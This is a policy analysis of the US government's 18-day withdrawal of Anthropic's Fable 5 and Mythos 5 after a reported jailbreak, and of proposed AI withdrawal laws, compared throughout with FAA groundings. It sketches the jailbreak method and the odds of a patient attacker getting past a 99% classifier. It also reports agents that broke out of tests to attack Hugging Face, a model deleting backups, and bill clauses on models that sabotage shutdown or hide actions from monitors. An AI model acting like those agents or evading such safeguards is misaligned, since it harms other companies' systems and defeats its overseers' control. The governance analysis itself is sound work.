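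Reporters who saw it described its reasoning differently. Bloomberg reported, in a story reprinted by News Times, that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters reported that he warned of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Both accounts could be true if Lutnick named a type of risk without explaining how Fable 5 had created it. The link to Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from officials and others who spoke afterwards.

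The claim that China had already gained access is the least well supported part of the story. Unnamed sources told Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) mentions a different worry, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. That worry would at least explain why the order covered Mythos 5.

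### How serious was the jailbreak?

The fullest public case for the order came from David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and co-chair of the president's science council. In a post the next day, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the administration then acted "reluctantly". He argued that a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon was almost certainly serious. He presented all this as his belief, based on conversations inside and outside government, so it is partly second-hand. Senior officials gave Politico a similar account, describing export controls as a last resort.

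Anthropic said the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In its statement on the evening of the order, Anthropic described the results as a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. In a later account, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities.

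When Fable 5's safeguards work as intended, they pass blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could also find the flaws described in Amazon's report. This is strong evidence that the material in the report was not very dangerous. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

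It is less clear what else the technique could have unlocked. Fable 5's safeguards restricted a model that Anthropic describes as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic says it had set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak unlocked only requests within that margin. That may well be right, but officials who had received the report the night before had little means of checking it.

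Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the case for acting first. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the conservative choice was to "stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later". The FAA used much the same reasoning for the MD-11. Users could also fall back on Opus 4.8, which made a false alarm less harmful. A pause of a day or two therefore seems defensible. Keeping Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks is much harder to justify on the public evidence, since other researchers could have repeated Anthropic's comparison with weaker models within days.

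Most of the outside experts who spoke up opposed the order. More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives asked the government to lift it, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). Others objected mainly to the process. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute predicted that AI companies would start competing for political favours. An anonymous lawyer asked why a developer would volunteer its models for government testing if the results might be used like this.

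Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for controls on advanced AI, argued in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that industry should not write the rules because the referee has to be separate from the players. That supports the government's authority in general, but it doesn't help to judge whether officials used it well in June. In the same article, Helen Toner of Georgetown University called for a technically capable agency that would engage closely with developers, and said neither side should have full control.

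### Was Anthropic singled out?

Commerce did not restrict the other models that could reproduce Amazon's findings, so GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 stayed on sale. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level and so were not national security threats.

The official's answer is reasonable if the danger was the capability behind the safeguards, because bypassing a weaker model's safeguards gives an attacker less. But Commerce then needed evidence that this jailbreak could reach the stronger capability, and the results in Amazon's report did not provide it. If the danger was the behaviour in the report, the order covered too few models, because several shared that behaviour. The FAA has to settle this kind of question before it issues an airworthiness directive. The House members asked Commerce whether it had evaluated all models against the same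 standard, and requested the results.

The order's inclusion of Mythos 5 was also strange. Its approved users already had fewer safeguards, so a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from them. Concern about who those users were might have been a reason, but a different remedy would have suited it better, such as removing only the users who raised concern.

People suspected political motives because of an earlier dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In late February and early March, the government labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon was right to throw Anthropic out.

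On August 27, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the earlier measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. The ruling did not concern the Commerce Department's order. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government would probably fight the ruling.

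There is also evidence against targeting. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request, so officials were not worried about Anthropic alone. But OpenAI received only a request, before a full public launch, whereas Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties three days after its launch. Anthropic had refused a request before it received the order, which may fully explain the difference. The public evidence doesn't settle the motive, but the government should have expected people to doubt the order because it had just punished Anthropic illegally and refused to publish the order.

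### Eighteen days without the models

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Network defenders were among the worst affected by the withdrawal. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that many companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences before attackers gained similar tools. Gloster also warned that restrictions by nationality break up security teams, which often include foreign staff.

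The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it was withdrawn. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The lesson for America's allies was to depend less on American models.

Customers had little recourse. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) explains that many contracts offer credits for short outages and a right to cancel after long ones, and an 18-day suspension fell between the two. The law firm's client, the US company Legion LegalTech, sued the government on June 23 and asked a judge to set the order aside (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so the court never decided whether the order was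 legal.

### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and talks continued almost daily. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei stayed largely out of the negotiations, and his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick.

On June 26, Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which listed the approved organisations in an annex and also covered their foreign employees. Anthropic therefore had to identify only a user's organisation, not their nationality. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone. Officials may have restored Mythos 5 first because they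 trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted any filter.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, although customers of the big cloud companies waited a little longer. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding.

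A 99% block rate would not by itself stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic replies that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and a long run of blocked requests should also alert its monitoring staff. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

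Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers examined both the old and new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgement applies to the old safeguards too, the government's testers thought well of the protection whose failure had prompted the order, and their opinion would have been useful on June 12.

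The June 30 letter also recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic said it would give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

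It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first two and high on ease of discovery, since asking a model to fix flaws in a codebase takes little ingenuity. Such a scale would have given the two sides common criteria for their dispute on June 12.

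### Comparing the order with an airworthiness directive

The table checks Lutnick's letter of June 12 for the main elements of an airworthiness directive.

| Element | In the letter? | What Anthropic received |
|---|---|---|
| Stated defect | Mostly missing | A risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, without details |
| Applicability | Present | Two named models, for every foreign person anywhere |
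| Required action | Present, but not a repair | Get a licence before giving a foreign person access |
| Compliance time | Present | Immediately |
| Alternative compliance | In part | A procedure for licence applications, but no reported option to substitute other safeguards |
| Route back into service | Missing | A requirement that applied "until further notice" |
| Review | None reported | Anthropic or a customer could go to court |

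The FAA's emergency order against the 737 MAX may be a fairer comparison. It also prescribed no repair and had no end date, but the FAA published it with reasons and had to begin a proceeding at once. Six days after the Commerce letter, the House members were still asking what would lead the department to lift the restrictions and who would decide.

The most useful public guidance on how to end the restrictions came from Sacks, who was not in charge of them. He wrote that Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote more loosely that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Another developer could not tell from Lutnick's statement what it would have to do in the same position.

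The June 30 letter did not fill these gaps. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic's rivals also learned nothing about the standard that would apply to them.

### Feasibility and benefit

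The case shows that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn worldwide within hours, because it needs to reach only one company. Anthropic switched off both models less than five hours after the letter arrived, whereas the FAA allows a day just to send out an emergency directive. Commerce could also restore Mythos 5 to chosen organisations before it released Fable 5 to the public. All of this depended on a developer that obeyed, controlled every route to its models and was subject to American law.

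The benefit of the withdrawal is unknown, because the 18 days might have passed without a serious attack even if the models had stayed available. On June 12, Anthropic said it had received no reports of a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result, but the model had been out for only three days.

Investigators could have gathered better evidence by searching Anthropic's 30-day traffic records for other people using the same technique and checking what they obtained. Independent testers could also have spent a few days trying to push the technique beyond Amazon's results. If neither effort had found anything serious, officials would have had good reason to return Fable 5 to service well before July.

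## Who may order a model withdrawn, and on what test

Congress has never passed a law for withdrawing an unsafe AI model, so in June the Commerce Department used export controls instead. The European Union does have such a law, and members of Congress have drafted several since the summer. Most of these drafts give the decision to one cabinet secretary and limit it to disasters. They differ more on when a judge gets involved, how long an order lasts, and whether the harm must already have happened.

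### Powers already in force

Article 93 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to make these requests has applied since August 2, 2026, a year after the providers' own duties began. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly concerned delays to a different part of the Act, on high-risk AI systems.

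The text is oddly vague about the test for withdrawal. The Commission may request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal doesn't repeat that condition, so only the general words "necessary and appropriate" clearly apply to it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats withdrawal as the most extreme remedy for non-compliance or serious systemic risk. That reading is sensible because withdrawal is harsher than mitigation, but a provider facing a recall would probably dispute it.

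The EU procedure suits a case that officials build over weeks. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can bring in independent experts and demand access to a model, including its source code. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The Act's recitals (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) give providers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation, which normally allows a company at least ten working days to respond before the authorities act. An emergency withdrawal would depend on that regulation's exception for urgent cases.

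In the United States, practice no longer matches official policy. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary framework for national security assessments and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing the administration's review of new models as a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework behind the review, so outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

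Officials may have good reason to keep some of this secret, since a detailed threshold for dangerous biological knowledge could help someone stay just under it. But that doesn't justify hiding who makes the decision or how a company can appeal.

Several states also have AI laws, but they were not designed for withdrawing models. The laws in California, New York and Illinois concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California implements its law, SB 53, to affect AI governance well beyond the state. But SB 53 does not let California officials withdraw a model, even after an alarming incident report.

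### The proposals

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of options published in June alongside Amodei's essay, suggests that an agency could fine a developer, stop it from deploying further models or, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use. Anthropic later circulated a draft bill in Congress. Politico obtained the draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main terms.

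Members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced two bills on July 23. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the California Democrat Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give a similar power to the Commerce Secretary. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored it with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19 (Targeted News Service), but Obernolte has not formally joined that version.

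On the same day, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before any advanced model is released. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two bills with the revised FRONTIER Act and finds that all three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

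| Measure | Status | Who decides | What must be shown | Role of the courts | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Enacted | European Commission | Non-compliance or serious systemic risk, on the usual reading | After the decision | No fixed limit |
| US export controls | Enacted; no court has ruled on their use against a hosted model | Commerce Department | A national security ground | After the order | Until lifted |
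| California's SB 53 | Enacted | Nobody | It contains no power to withdraw a model | None | None |
| Amodei's essay and Anthropic's framework | Proposed | An agency, perhaps through a court | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas, or a failure to evaluate properly | Before, or soon after in urgent cases | Urgent orders could end unless a court upholds them |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Proposed | Commerce, through a court | An imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Before | Not reported |
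| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Homeland Security Secretary | A "covered incident" has occurred | After the order | No fixed limit |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Proposed | Commerce Secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Only after a final order | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 |
| SAFE AI Act | Proposed | Commerce Secretary | "Serious and immediate danger", in a sponsor's words | Sponsors promise due process | Not given in the announcement |

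### How far the FAA analogy goes

Amodei bases his argument for an FAA-style regulator partly on timing. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and a law written then might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency rules. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to justify mandatory tests, and his main evidence is the hacking ability of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview.

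That evidence concerns only one of the four risks he wants the law to cover. He expects biological risks to follow soon and thinks serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed a proposal from OpenAI and raised a related problem. It objected that the most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that don't exist yet.

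This is a serious objection to certifying models before release, because a certifier has to decide how safe is safe enough. It matters less for withdrawals, since an official who has records of a model breaking into strangers' computers can act on them without a complete theory of model safety. The FAA's power to order fixes is therefore probably easier to copy than its power to certify, although Amodei's proposal covers testing and auditing at much greater length.

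Anthropic's draft bill also departs from aviation practice. According to The Next Web, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The FAA can ground an aircraft on its own finding and defend the decision in court later. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. He may be right about the range of legal options, since export controls are so flexible. But using export controls this way stretches an unrelated law, and officials could lose that power in the first serious court case.

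### Who should decide

In aviation, career engineers draft an airworthiness directive and a division director signs it. The American AI bills would give the decision to a cabinet secretary. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need that official's agreement.

A cabinet secretary is accountable to Congress and may be more willing than a mid-level official to switch off a product that hundreds of millions of people use. The disadvantage is that a secretary could use the power for political ends. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary who restricted Fable 5, would also have held this power, and the administration he served in had already punished Anthropic unlawfully.

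A technical assessment could restrain the Secretary, but the FRONTIER Act makes it easy to avoid. The Secretary must prepare one before a final order only "if the Secretary has published methods bearing on the finding", so a Secretary who had published none could skip the assessment. Congress could close this gap by requiring a written assessment in every case and letting the Under Secretary attach a dissent.

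Lieu's bill gives the power to Homeland Security, which would act through the head of its cybersecurity agency and consult Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. That agency knows how to handle fast-moving incidents, which is useful when a model is attacking networks. It is less suited to judging whether a chatbot gives dangerous help with biology. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, but it is part of Commerce, which the bill gives only a consulting role.

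Anthropic offers an option it calls "cabined discretion", under which an agency could act only on particular violations, not on its own assessment of risk. The violations include a missing evaluation, an unqualified evaluator, or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. An agency with few experts could apply such rules, and a hostile official would have less room to invent a danger. But the agency would depend on evaluators to notice a danger first, whereas the FAA can act on an airline's report or on crash wreckage.

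Depending on evaluators is riskier if developers choose and pay them. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results (Bot Mutiny). This resembles Boeing's employees approving Boeing's designs, though outside evaluators would have other clients. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but the 72 hours would start only when they completed their assessment. Aircraft manufacturers' reporting deadline has the same weakness.

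The FRONTIER Act is stricter. Its evaluators need a licence, must show they are independent of the industry, and can lose the licence if models they verified turn out to be inadequately protected. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. That looks like the best way to give officials their own evidence, if the government can hire the evaluators. Congress would have to provide far more than the center's current $15 million budget.

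### How much danger is enough

The FAA's test has no minimum number of deaths. The agency grounded the Elixir even though the United States had only about three of them. The FRONTIER Act, much like California's SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Under a 50-casualty minimum, the FAA could not have grounded the Elixir or the Vision Jet.

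The model that deletes backups shows what such a threshold leaves out. Suppose that it destroys the files of 10,000 companies on the same day, at a cost of $10,000 each:

10,000 × $10,000 = $100 million

That is a tenth of the damage the FRONTIER Act requires, even if a court treats all 10,000 failures as a single incident. If the failures happened a few at a time over several years, the total could pass $1 billion without any incident coming close to the threshold. The AI Kill Switch Act requires $100 million in damage or ten deaths, so the one-day version would just qualify, but the Secretary could act on the damage only after it had occurred.

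Lieu's bill can apply before any damage occurs. Its definition of a "covered incident" also includes a model that sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. The clause about unintended goals is very broad if read literally, because models pursue slightly wrong goals all the time. The bill partly limits this by requiring that any action be "proportionate" to the incident.

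The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so the bill covers a present risk even if the catastrophe itself isn't close. If a widely available model could help someone build a biological weapon, the risk arguably exists as soon as people can use the model, even if nobody has tried. Judges might resist this reading because it makes the word "imminent" nearly redundant. Congress should say which meaning it intends, since the first emergency order could depend on it.

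*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Congresswoman Sara Jacobs as promising that the SAFE AI Act will include "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Like aviation's "unsafe condition", this wording sets no number of casualties. But the word "immediate" makes it narrower than the FAA's standard, because the FAA can act on a defect that is only likely to develop in other aircraft, and it can set a deadline months away when the danger is not urgent.

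There is a reasonable case for a high threshold. Nearly every model does something harmful for somebody, and an official who could withdraw a product over any such harm would have enormous power over the industry. Aviation regulators deal with this by fitting the remedy to the danger, so a modest defect might lead only to a new page in the flight manual. The FRONTIER Act also allows narrow orders, such as those that restrict certain users or apply only when a safeguard is missing. But it requires the same finding of catastrophic risk for a small restriction as for a complete shutdown.

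A better law would set two tests. An agency could order a specific fix or restriction if it found that a model repeatedly takes a defined harmful action under realistic conditions, and that the problem is likely to affect other users. To withdraw the model from everyone, the agency would need evidence of much greater danger. It could then order a fix or restriction in response to the deleted backups, but could not shut down the whole product because of them.

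### Which tests would have reached the agent incidents?

Lieu cited the Hugging Face attack when he unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act, but his bill might not have covered it, because a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were being tested. Anthropic's four incidents also began as tests.

A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and that an environment from which 700 agents attack another company is not controlled. The lawyer could also argue that the break-in occurred on Hugging Face's systems, outside the test. Both arguments are plausible, but the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't limit to controlled environments. Congress could remove the doubt by ending the exemption as soon as a model affects a system whose owner has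 not agreed to take part.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no such exemption. It covers a developer's internal use of a model as well as deployment, so it could have applied to OpenAI's unreleased research model. The Act's list of dangerous conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. But nobody died, and the published accounts don't suggest losses anywhere near $1 billion, so the Secretary would have had to argue that agents that had attacked one company might foreseeably cause a catastrophe at another. That argument would have been quite strong after the break-in but much weaker on July 5, when OpenAI had found only that the agents had taken over an internal service.

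Anthropic's draft bill would probably have been harder to use. It also covers cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's controls, but the government would have had to prove a foreseeable and imminent risk on the same scale. By the time OpenAI connected the attack to its test, the attack was over, so a judge might well have found no imminent risk.

The European Commission could have examined GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 as models already on the market, if it had held the power in July. The AI Act sets no minimum number of casualties for systemic risk. But OpenAI never put its research model on the market, so the Act probably would not have covered the main model involved in the attack.

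The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act had these cases in mind, because Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". An attack in progress would surely be a serious and immediate danger. The bill would also have evaluators test models before developers use them internally, which might catch such behaviour before an attack starts. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported a similar effort by Representative Suhas Subramanyam after the incident.

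Aviation's test would have been the easiest to meet. An official would have needed to find that the agents' behaviour endangered others and was likely to recur wherever the same model ran with similar tools and weak limits. OpenAI had evidence of both by the time the agents had taken over its internal service. The right order at that stage would have been a narrow one, barring further tests with this model until outsiders had checked the isolation. This would have delayed some of OpenAI's research without losing it any customers.

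### A judge before or after

The argument for involving a judge first is stronger for AI than for aircraft. An airworthiness directive applies to everyone who owns a particular design, so it is awkward to use against one person. An order against a model nearly always applies to one company, which officials may dislike. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, considers the lack of due process in June a serious problem even if the government was right about the danger.

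Going to court would delay a withdrawal less than it might seem, because federal judges can grant a temporary restraining order within a day, if necessary before hearing the other side. Lack of evidence is the greater difficulty. In the first hours after an incident, officials may have little more than a worrying report, and a judge who demands proof of an imminent catastrophe will refuse the order. The FAA had about that much evidence when it grounded the MD-11.

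The July version of the FRONTIER Act goes too far the other way. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the Secretary decides there is no time for that, the order can come first. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary chooses the hearing officer and needs only "adequate evidence" to support the order.

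Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order may last up to 45 days, and courts can hear only certain constitutional claims against it until the Secretary issues a final order. The 18-day withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could therefore have begun and ended under the Act without a judge considering the evidence.

The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force unless the court decides otherwise, and the court may overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Anyone who violates an order faces civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can bring ten years in prison. These penalties make a company unlikely to ignore an order, even one it thinks may be unlawful.

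The AI Kill Switch Act gives developers a faster way to challenge an order. A company has 48 hours to ask the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, and the bill doesn't require it to wait for the Secretary's answer. Neither step automatically suspends the order.

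Anthropic's framework describes a compromise that seems better than either extreme. In an emergency, the agency could restrict a model at once, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Officials could respond to a danger within hours, knowing they would have to defend the decision. Two weeks would probably be long enough to test a reported jailbreak properly and short enough to limit the damage from a bad order.

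### When an order should end

A time limit forces officials to look at the evidence again. Under the FRONTIER Act, a final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding on current facts. The developer can also apply to have the order lifted and must receive an answer within 14 days. Every order must state the criteria for ending it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. Anthropic received none of these protections in June.

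With a time limit, an unsafe model may return to use because an official missed a deadline. Engineers needed 20 months to return the 737 MAX to service. To keep a model out of use that long, the Commerce Secretary would have to follow a full 45-day provisional order with a final order and six renewals. Writing seven explanations in 20 months is a fair amount of paperwork, but it is a reasonable requirement for a government that has taken someone's product out of use.

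The FRONTIER Act also stops the Secretary from issuing one provisional order after another on the same facts. Without that rule, an official could keep a model offline indefinitely and never reach the stage where a court can intervene. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date and doesn't say what a company must do to have an order lifted. Lieu could borrow both provisions from the FRONTIER Act.

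### Political abuse and free speech

A government could use any of these powers to punish a critic. Anthropic proposes that the agency hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standard, and that nobody gain or lose for reasons unrelated to a model's evaluation record or dangerous capabilities. Under such a rule, officials would have had to explain in June why they restricted Fable 5 but left on sale other models that could reproduce the reported results. The rule would also make it harder for a company to use a safety complaint against a competitor.

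The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent improvised orders by making its emergency procedure the government's only way to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Even the president would have to use it. This would address the Cato Institute's complaint that officials had used a novel tool in June after an obscure and debatable evaluation.

But the rule depends on the reason officials give. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military-intelligence users would obtain the models, and did not mention an imminent catastrophe. A later Secretary could give the same reason and argue that export law still applied. Congress could prevent this by applying the rule to any order whose main effect is to withdraw a model from the general public, whatever the stated reason.

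The developer's right to go to court has a similar gap. While a provisional order is in force, the FRONTIER Act preserves claims that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, violates the Constitution. It doesn't clearly preserve a claim that accepts the law but alleges that the Secretary used it to retaliate for criticism, which is the kind of claim Anthropic won on in August. Judges are reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims altogether, so they might allow the case anyway, but a company with its main product offline shouldn't have to rely on that.

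Defining precisely which harms count helps protect free speech. Londono worries that officials with vague powers over AI companies will use them to control what models say, and this objection has some merit against a test as open as "danger". A high casualty threshold, such as 50 deaths, protects speech because a chatbot's political opinions will not meet it. A short list of harms, such as physical injury, destroyed property and unauthorised access to computers, would protect speech about as well and also cover smaller hazards.

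Information that helps people cause harm is a harder case. The FRONTIER Act excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form, but not if the only other source is another general-purpose AI model. Anthropic's best defence in June was that several other models could find the same software flaws. The Secretary could have answered that rival models don't count. Anthropic could have pointed to another clause, which covers help with a cyber weapon only when that help "is not publicly available". The two clauses support different answers, and a court would have to reconcile them.

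The July text is weak on another safeguard, publication. The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, but has no duty to publish provisional ones. Congress would receive a copy within three days, but customers who had lost a product they relied on might learn nothing official for six weeks. By contrast, the FAA published its reasons for grounding the MAX.

### Large companies and small ones

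Critics often warn that AI regulation protects the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors. The warning applies most clearly to licensing schemes like the MONITOR Act, because a new company would need approval before its first sale, but a power to withdraw unsafe models costs a developer little until officials use it.

The bills also exempt smaller companies from many duties. The FRONTIER Act would require a licensed evaluator only for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, but its emergency power covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. This division is good because regular audits are expensive, while an emergency order concerns a particular danger. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from AI in the previous year, so a start-up could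 release an equally dangerous model and remain outside the shutdown power until its AI revenue reached that threshold.

Computing thresholds may also become outdated as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power. The July version of the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold but not lower it. Anthropic suggests eventually adding a threshold based on what a model can do. An emergency power seems better served by that kind of threshold from the start, because officials will already be dealing with a particular model and have some evidence of what it has done.

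Congress may also act too slowly for any of this to matter soon. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately (Hashim and colleagues). For more than a year, the Secretary could stop a dangerous model but would lack most of the testing system meant to identify one. Congress could reduce that gap by requiring incident reports and government access to models from the day the emergency power begins.

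## Carrying out a model grounding and lifting it

An official with the power to restrict a model still has to decide how far to restrict it. The options below run from least to most disruptive.

| Action | Hazards it can address | Hazards it cannot address |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten a safeguard | A known jailbreak or a recognisable type of dangerous request | Harm that follows from an innocent request, such as deleted backups |
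| Remove tools or autonomy | Agents that take harmful actions themselves | Dangerous information in written answers |
| Limit users | Misuse by strangers | A fault that trusted users meet in ordinary work |
| Return to an earlier model | A fault that the new model introduced | A fault that both models share |
| Stop outside service | Nearly any harm through copies that the developer or its cloud partners run for customers | Harm from the developer's own use, or from copies elsewhere |
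| Stop the developer's internal use | Agents that break out of tests or interfere with the company's research | Harm from copies that other people hold |
| Secure the weights | Theft, or an agent copying the model to another machine | Copies that have already left |

A more disruptive action doesn't always give more protection. The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face had no customers, so stopping outside service would have achieved nothing. A regulator should first find out where the dangerous copies are running and what they can reach, then choose the least disruptive action that covers them. For the model that deletes backups, that probably means removing its ability to delete files while people keep using it for everything else.

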